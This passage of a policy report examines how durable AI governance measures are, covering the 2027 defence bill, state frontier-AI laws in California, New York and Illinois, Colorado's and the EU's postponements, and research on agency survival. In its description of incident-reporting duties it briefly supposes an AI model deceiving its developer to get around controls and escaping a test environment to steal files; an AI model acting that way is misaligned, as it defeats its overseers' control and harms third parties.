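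The House passed its version of the FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. That could help the department notice problems in its own systems, but it would not create a general duty on developers. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version in July, citing Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a text that only a Senate committee had approved.

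In November the effort to add AI provisions focused on chip exports, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The House leaders of both parties supported including chip restrictions in the final bill. None of the proposals that Lau and colleagues listed in early December would have written the institute into federal law.

### The November 2026 elections

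From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The Democratic majorities are large but not enough to make law without Republicans. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

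When the new Congress begins, H.R. 9363 will lose its committee approval and the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, which gives it a better start than most bills. Members of both parties in the House also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

Incoming leaders have been clearer about investigations than about legislation. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, joked that the party would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own powers. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee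 on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

Without a special committee, a broad AI bill could have to pass through many committees, as the Great American AI Act draft did. Several incoming members and senior Democrats also have their own plans. Senator Mark Warner has proposed NIST-led model testing, and senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed backs a new independent safety agency. Among Republicans, Morgan Luttrell of Texas joined Democrat Ritchie Torres in proposing a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. The board would open investigations by majority vote but have no enforcement power, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. A board is harder to control than a single director because officials would have to influence several people.

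Annual spending laws may be the new majority's most practical tool, since the government needs them to keep running. Democrats could try to use them to require the institute to publish its assessments, or to bar it from spending money on moving staff to the White House. Such conditions usually last only a year and need Trump's signature, but Congress could pass them without first settling the argument over state law.

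## AI statutes under pressure: California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and the EU

While Congress argued over its bills, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Colorado and the EU had adopted broader AI laws in 2024. These five cases help test whether statutes hold up better than the orders and offices of 2023.

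So far, the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois have survived a hostile federal administration. But Colorado's legislature replaced its AI act before any company had to comply, and EU legislators postponed a large part of theirs.

### What the three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and became the model for the other two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving computation out of the main run.

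Most of the duties fall on large developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its own internal use of models;
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
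- publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Smaller companies above the compute threshold only have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report incidents. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under it.

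A catastrophic risk involves harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth, which the FRONTIER Act also lists, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If a model escaped a test environment and stole another company's files, causing $5 million in damage but hurting nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model's conduct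 fell into the fourth category. Most small incidents fall outside the duty, although they are the most likely to reveal a gradual change in behaviour.

New York legislators passed a rather different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which she promised published frameworks with standardised criteria and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

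She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law repeals the 2025 version and replaces it with text based on California's wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

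Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls New York's and California's frameworks and transparency reports identical. The two laws differ more in how they are administered. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which charges large developers for the cost of running the law. Every two years, these developers must file a statement naming their owners or pay $1,000 for each day they are late. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting duties. California's officials can only recommend changes to their law's definitions, including the compute threshold, so changing them requires a new statute.

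Illinois added the outside audits that New York had dropped. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules are stronger than the White House Accord, under which auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. However, the Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could still pass.

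| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
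| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State's first summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois fines and reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

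### How much of the federal duty the states replaced

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere. That seems right for publication, since a framework posted online for California regulators can also be read in Texas.

The state laws also create a public record, which the federal duty did not, because companies sent their answers to BIS in confidence. Under SB 53, a developer that loosens its own safety threshold must publish the new version and explain why. Researchers can save these versions and compare them over the years, and no White House official can stop their publication. A company can still comply while lowering its standards a little every year, as long as it publishes and justifies each change. Companies also choose their own tests,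 so their results may not be comparable.

The three state laws do not replace the advance warning that the quarterly notices to BIS would have given, because none of them requires developers to report planned training runs or large clusters. A state may first learn of a model when its developer releases it, or from a summary of the risks of internal use if the developer has assessed them.

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and the public gets only anonymised totals. This is reasonable protection for trade secrets and security, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an agency reads the reports carefully.

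### The moratorium, the order and the FTC

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with a fellow Republican collapsed. The vote still mattered, because the moratorium was the only federal attempt to stop state AI laws that would have had the force of a statute. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

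Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge those laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This money is what remains of a 2021 grant programme after states have paid to build networks.

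The threat did not deter the states that matter most for frontier models. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In May 2026 the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Pritzker presented the act as a substitute for federal law, saying Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Springfield Business Journal reported. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

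It is harder to know how many bills legislators softened or never introduced because of the order. A state with less money and a smaller AI industry than New York might take a threat to its broadband grant more seriously. The order may therefore have limited the spread of such laws without weakening existing ones.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a request that changed no law by itself. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about AI systems whose makers steer their outputs towards undisclosed objectives. Colorado had already replaced its AI Act by then, but according to Broadband Breakfast, the draft also claims that federal regulation implicitly overrides laws such as that act wherever the two conflict.

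The FTC's argument does not fit the laws on frontier developers well. It may have some force against a state that pressures companies to alter what their models say, if users don't know about the change. But SB 53 and its two successors require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which they can do without changing their models' outputs.

### Why the president can't repeal a state law

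Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, statutes and regulations that agencies issue under power Congress gave them. An executive order can displace a state law only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power, and no statute gives it to him over state AI laws in general. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

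The order's text is consistent with this. Trump told his lawyers to go to court, where they must persuade a judge that a particular state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The funding threat is also legally vulnerable, because Congress controls federal spending and a state could argue that officials had added a condition Congress never approved.

An FTC policy statement can't settle the matter either, because it would announce how the commission reads the law, and judges could disagree. EPIC told the commission in July that it had no authority to preempt state law. The commission could try to issue a binding regulation instead, but it would have to show that Congress had given it that power.

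By the end of November 2026 no court had ruled on the task force's or the commission's arguments. The nearest sign came from a private lawsuit over a different Californian law, which requires companies to disclose training data. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that at a hearing on 18 November a panel of federal appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's attempt to block that law. The judges cited recent decisions upholding laws that made companies disclose information about drug prices and climate change. SB 53 also consists mostly of disclosure duties, so a ruling for California would probably make it safer from legal challenge. But judges' questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to how they will decide.

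The industry's best argument is about cost. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that a single federal standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. It also covers AI laws of every kind. The three frontier laws are the weakest example of costly differences between state laws, because a developer can write one framework for all three and meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

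Congress could still override all three laws by passing pending bills that contain preemption clauses. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An administration that wanted to hide a model's risks could try to use the contract exception by writing secrecy terms into its contracts. It's unclear how far a court would allow this, and there is no public sign that anyone has tried it.

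### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024, but stated reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. The act covered AI used in "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and aimed mainly to prevent discrimination.

The duties in Colorado's AI law were to begin on 1 February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025 legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026. xAI then sued to block the law, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May, nearly two years after signing the original law, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it before its duties took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027.

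The table compares the main duties of the 2024 act with those of its replacement, as described in Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). Deployers are organisations, such as employers and banks, that use an AI system to make decisions.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
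| Assess each system's impact, every year and after major changes | Deployers | Dropped |
| Tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Give deployers technical documentation | Developers, including how they tested for discrimination | Kept, covering uses, training data, limitations and human review |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Deployers | Kept, within 30 days |
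| Let people correct their data and get a human review | Deployers, with human review where technically feasible | Kept, with human review where "commercially reasonable" |

EPIC complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", and the table supports this. Someone who is refused a loan will still learn that an automated system played a part and can ask for a human review. But the bank no longer has to check whether the system refuses some groups more often than others, which an applicant can't tell from one refusal letter. The yearly assessments would also have shown whether a system was getting worse. OMB made nearly the opposite choice for federal agencies in 2025, when it kept testing but dropped the duty to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision.

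Defenders of the replacement also have a reasonable case. The 2024 act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from yearly assessments, but larger ones had to assess systems they had bought and might not be able to inspect. Its "reasonable care" standard also left companies unsure what would satisfy a court. A narrower law that officials enforce might protect people better than a broad one they keep postponing. But it is uncertain whether Colorado will enforce the new law either.

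On 27 April the court entered an order, agreed to by the parties, that bars Colorado's attorney general from opening investigations or cases under either version of the law. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI to suspend the law. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to make that request, and the state was still holding hearings on the regulations in late October.

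If Colorado adopts the regulations on 15 December 2026, xAI could file as late as 12 January 2027. If the court then took three months to decide, the attorney general could act only on conduct after 26 April, nearly four months after the law's official start. The order would protect companies for that whole period even if a new attorney general took office, whereas under ordinary non-enforcement a later official can often pursue companies for what they did in the meantime.

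This is the task force's clearest success, as the state agreed to wait even though no court had ruled the law invalid. But federal pressure can't be the main reason for the law's troubles, because legislators first postponed it four months before Trump signed his order, and Polis had doubts from the day he signed the law. The lawsuit probably helped people in Colorado who already wanted a weaker law.

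### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. Duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. Some of these were due to start in August 2026 and the rest in August 2027.

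In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One reason was that the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready. Many companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the Trump administration had been attacking European technology rules. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

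Duties on systems used in areas such as hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those on AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus also added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate images of real people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

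The EU's duties on general-purpose models remained in place and are the closest foreign counterpart to Biden's reporting rule. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the US one, so it covers many more models. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The notice may come before training ends, so European officials can learn about large models earlier than officials in any American state.

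The EU example also shows how much longer a statute takes to change. The Omnibus needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments and took about eight months from proposal to law, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in a day. The eight months gave opponents time to object, but the Omnibus still changed the high-risk timetable.

### Duties in force and duties still waiting

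Whether a duty had already started seems to have mattered more than which legislature passed it.

| Duties | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| Colorado AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Postponed, then replaced; the new law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 90 days after signing | Rewritten; starts on 1 January 2027 |
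| EU, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 | Unchanged, not yet started |

Legislators cut back, rewrote or delayed three sets of duties, all before companies had to follow them in practice. Duties are probably easier to change at that stage. Companies have spent little on compliance, so a delay saves them most of the cost. Nobody relies on the law yet, because no applicant has received an explanation and no researcher has used a published report. Once the duties apply, companies have hired staff and written documents, and those that complied may want their rivals to do the same.

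New York is the least clear example. Hochul's rewrite cut the fines but also required detailed published frameworks, so it partly replaced one kind of duty with another.

A simpler possible explanation is that the duties that survived did so because they were less demanding, since legislators tend to give light duties early dates and demanding ones late dates. SB 53 was designed to be light. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and SB 53 imposed publication and reporting duties instead. Companies that already published safety frameworks voluntarily had little reason to fight it. The EU's duties on general-purpose models are more demanding than SB 53 and also survived, which counts against this explanation, but they are only one case.

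The Illinois law is the most important one to watch because its audits, the most demanding duty in the three state laws on frontier developers, don't start until January 2028. That is almost 18 months after Pritzker signed it, about as long as it took for Colorado's act to begin to unravel. The unanimous House vote makes a retreat less likely, because legislators who changed their minds would have to explain turning against a law that no one in the House voted against.

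### No hostile successor yet

None of these statutes has yet faced a hostile successor government in its own jurisdiction. The governors who signed the New York and Colorado laws also signed the changes to them. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed the EU's AI Act and when it proposed delaying it. The EU came closest to a change of government when voters elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024, after the old one had approved the act. The new Parliament delayed the act at the Commission's request but did not repeal it.

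The state laws have so far survived the Trump administration, their most determined opponent, but a federal administration can't repeal state laws. Trump did have the power to revoke Biden's reporting duty, and he used it. A fair comparison would require a California governor and legislature that wanted to repeal SB 53.

The governor's party is unlikely to change soon in California, New York, Illinois or Colorado. Newsom in California and Polis in Colorado both leave office in January 2027 because of term limits. But according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats flipped six governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30. They held 24 before, so they appear to have lost none, and all four states will keep Democratic governors.

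A hostile government could weaken these laws without repealing them. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can seek the main fines, and New York's act expressly rules out lawsuits by private citizens. An attorney general who disliked the law could decline to bring cases. Voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, which makes it harder for one person to stop enforcement. But in California and Illinois, governors control the agencies that receive the reports and could leave those agencies without the staff to read them.

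New York's office has more protection from budget cuts because developers pay for it, but its rules are easier to undo. A later regulation could remove any extra reporting duties the office adds by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. California's whistleblower provisions depend least on officials. An employee who assesses catastrophic risks and is fired for reporting them can sue without waiting for the attorney general, and recover legal fees if the case succeeds.

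## How long other agencies, orders and statutes have lasted

The AI cases are few and recent, and one president accounts for most of what happened in the US. Political scientists have followed hundreds of US agencies and thousands of executive orders over much longer periods. In their data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be abolished in a given year as agencies created by executive action. But nearly all of this research records only whether a body or order still existed, which is one of the five measures of durability.

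### The hazard rate

Most of these studies use a hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose a government creates 100 offices, closes 10 in the first year, and closes nine of the remaining 90 in the second. The hazard rate is 10% in both years. If it stays at 10%, about 59 offices remain after five years and about 35 after ten.

Researchers prefer the hazard rate to a simple count of survivors because the agencies in a study have different ages. An office that opened in 1990 and still existed when the data ended in 1997 could have closed in 1998 or lasted for decades. A hazard model counts its seven years of survival without assuming that it will last forever.

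### Are agencies immortal?

Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15%) had disappeared by 1973, a hazard rate of roughly a third of one percent a year.

His method missed many agency closures. An agency created in 1935 and closed in 1950 would not appear in either of the two years he compared, so his data omitted short-lived agencies like it. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those may be less secure.

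Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected both problems by using the government's yearly manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of the 426 he found, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62%, but it is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports. His main model covers 6,477 agency-years, so on average about 3.9% of agencies ended each year, more than ten times the rate implied by Kaufman's figures.

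Lewis counted an agency as surviving if it only changed its name or moved whole to another department. By that rule, the US AI institute has survived two renamings, and the UK AI institute has survived a renaming and a move to the Cabinet Office. Lewis's data would probably not have included the US institute, though, because he left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual. Small offices may well close more often and more quietly than the agencies he studied.

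When an agency ends in Lewis's data, some of its work often continues elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and lorries, it created a new board to carry on the remaining work. Lewis describes an older case that is closer to AI testing. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research body in the Agriculture Department, had angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices and a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. After Eisenhower took office in 1953, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its functions between two other agencies, and the research continued in some form.

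### What raises the risk

By Lewis's estimates, an agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The hazard was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as under divided government. Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard of those created by executive action.

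The table applies the first and last of these estimates to 100 agencies. The starting point is an assumed yearly hazard of 4% for agencies created by executive action under a friendly president. Lewis did not estimate that figure, but it is close to the average across all the agencies in his data.

| Agency created by | President | Yearly hazard | Left after 4 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
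| Executive action | Same party as at creation | 4% | 85 | 66 |
| Executive action | Other party | 6.7% | 76 | 50 |
| Statute | Same party as at creation | 2% | 92 | 82 |
| Statute | Other party | 3.3% | 87 | 71 |

On these figures, an agency with a statute and a hostile president is slightly more likely to survive than one with a friendly president and no statute. Most agencies without a statute survive a four-year term under a hostile president, so the US institute's survival in 2025 was not surprising.

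The institute faced worse conditions than the table allows for. Republicans held the House when the Commerce Department created it in 2023, and they controlled both chambers of Congress when Trump returned in 2025. In Lewis's models, an agency's risk of abolition is between 2.6 and 3.3 times as high under a hostile president and unified government as under a friendly president and divided government. The same models imply that this risk will fall by almost half when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. That matters little for the institute, because its losses in 2026 did not involve abolition.

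Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the same agencies after removing temporary ones and correcting some records. Of the remaining 398, 227 had ended. The risk of an agency ending started low, peaked at about five years and then declined. This contradicted the old belief they were testing, that an agency is in most danger just after its creation and becomes steadily safer as it gains allies.

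Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians wait to close an agency until they know whether it works well, because closing one is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse. Politicians learn this mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters, which take time to accumulate. The pattern remained after Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party, which counts against the simpler explanation that an agency's original supporters lose power after a few years. The peak is not sharp, because the estimates for the second and fifth years are statistically indistinguishable.

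Both AI institutes turned three in November 2026, so they may be at the age when agencies are most likely to be closed. But the US institute came closest to closing at 14 months, which better fits the old belief that agencies are most at risk when they are new, at least under a president willing to dismiss new staff in bulk.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that politicians closed fewer agencies when the federal deficit was high. Politicians usually justify closing an agency as a way to save money, but it costs money at first, for severance pay and moving the work elsewhere. Carpenter and Lewis estimated that when the deficit was $100 billion smaller, in 1995 dollars, an agency's risk of being closed at any given time was about 50% higher. The deficit was about $1.8 trillion during the dismissals and closures of 2025, far larger than any in their data, so this pattern may no longer hold.

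In their results, agencies created by a department head had about a third less hazard of termination than those created by executive order, and agencies created by statute had about two-thirds less. The difference between agencies created by department heads and by executive order is only marginally significant. If it is real, creation by the Commerce Department gave the US institute slightly better odds of survival than creation by Biden's order would have.

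### Does the statute do the protecting?

A statute probably protects an agency, because statutes are hard to repeal and the committees in Congress that know the agency may defend it. But a broad coalition might have protected the agency even without a statute. A president can create an office with few allies, whereas Congress usually writes an agency into law only if such a coalition wants it.

This kind of selection could produce all of Lewis's result. Imagine 100 agencies, half with broad support and a hazard of 2%, and half with narrow support and a hazard of 6%. Congress gives statutes to 40 of the broadly supported agencies and 10 of the others. The 50 agencies with statutes then have an average hazard of 2.8%, and the 50 without have 5.2%. A researcher comparing the groups would conclude that a statute nearly halves the risk, although statutes have no effect in this example.

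Lewis controlled for the parties in power, the economy, war, and whether an agency had its own line in the budget, but not for how much support an agency had when it began. In *Agencies by Presidential Design*, Howell and Lewis (2002) examined 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control than those created by legislation. They also found that presidents created more agencies on their own when Congress found it hard to legislate. This is a further reason for caution, because the two groups differ in their design and in the politics of the time, as well as in legal form.

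*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. It found that a programme's survival and size depended strongly on how far the party make-up of the current Congress differed from that of the Congress that had enacted it. Some programmes ended early even though Congress had approved them all. However, these were mostly spending programmes, which have beneficiaries in members' districts, while an AI testing office has few.

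How a statute passes also seems to affect how long it lasts. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), as summarised in Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive action that lasts* (2024), argued that later majorities are more likely to change laws that were complex or divisive when they passed. On that view, a short bill for the US institute with unanimous committee support would be safer than a long one that passed narrowly because it also displaced state laws.

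The evidence is consistent with statutes giving some protection of their own, though probably less than the raw factor of two. Officials who ignore a statute can be sued, but how much protection this gives depends on what the statute requires and what the courts will enforce.

### Most executive orders are never revoked

Most executive orders outlast the president who signed them, although Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term. Lowande and Poznansky studied nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, leaving ceremonial ones out of their main analysis, and found that presidents had never revoked 74% of them. In the next presidential term, 11% were revoked. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher under a president of the opposing party, and about three points higher for orders signed when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress.

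*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis to examine revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. Thrower argued that how long an order lasts depends partly on its own characteristics and partly on the later political climate, and her data supported this. She also hypothesized that orders signed under divided government last longer, because presidents who face an opposing Congress write more moderate ones. Biden signed his AI order under divided government, but it lasted less than 15 months. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, so it was much more exposed to revocation than an average order.

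Many revocations are routine cleanup, which weakens these figures. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, accounting for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described the revoked orders as obsolete or inactive. Thrower's main results weaken when Reagan's order is left out. In the longer data set, presidents from the signer's party carried out most revocations, and the signers themselves carried out 29%.

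The averages also include few first days with as many revocations as Trump's in January 2025. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how long presidential policies last, Barack Obama rescinded nine of George W. Bush's orders in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. Bush had revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year. Trump's list of 78 in January 2025 included memoranda as well as orders, but it was still several times longer. If future presidents follow his example, the historical revocation rate under opposing presidents will be too low.

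Lowande and Poznansky focused mainly on orders whose results a successor can't easily undo. They counted orders that released, moved, altered or assigned government property or staff, for example by selling land, declassifying documents or building something. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the rest. One of their examples is Trump's border wall. Biden paused construction in 2021, but the sections already built stayed up.

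The researchers had to judge each order from its text and assume officials had carried it out. A computer search sorted 63% of the orders, and human readers agreed with each other on 89% of the cases used to check the method. Hard-to-undo orders also seemed less affected by a change of party, but that difference was not statistically significant.

One of their examples of durability has since failed. They noted that the Environmental Protection Agency's environmental justice office had outlasted opposition from both Bush and Trump, and that the Clinton order behind its work was still in effect. Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, after it had lasted three decades, including his full first term. The agency moved to close its environmental justice offices that spring.

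Biden's reporting duty was easy to reverse because it left behind only confidential files. If it had produced a published register of large training runs, Trump could have stopped new entries but couldn't have recalled the copies that researchers had already downloaded.

### Bodies that kept their statutes and lost their work

Congress can close a statutory body without repealing the law that created it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972 to advise members on the effects of new technologies. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they stopped funding the office, and it closed in 1995. Their stated reason was to cut Congress's own budget, but Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

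The events since 2025 are a harder test, because a president rather than Congress was applying the pressure.

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the White House in 2004 to check that counterterrorism programmes respected people's rights. White House officials made more than 200 changes to its first report in 2007, and one member resigned in protest. Congress then rebuilt the board as an independent agency with five Senate-confirmed members who serve staggered six-year terms. No more than three can belong to one party.

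The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the board rebuilt under the new statute had no quorum until August 2012. It lacked one again from early 2017 until October 2018. Presidents and senators could cause these gaps without repealing anything, by leaving seats empty.

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer open investigations or issue reports in its own name, although staff could continue some existing work. Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer, so the two stayed out of office. The statute sets the length of members' terms but does not expressly limit the president's power to remove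 them early.

Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau unusually strong protection in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds it, so Congress doesn't have to approve its budget each year. Its director had a five-year term and, until a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, could be dismissed only for cause. The Court upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

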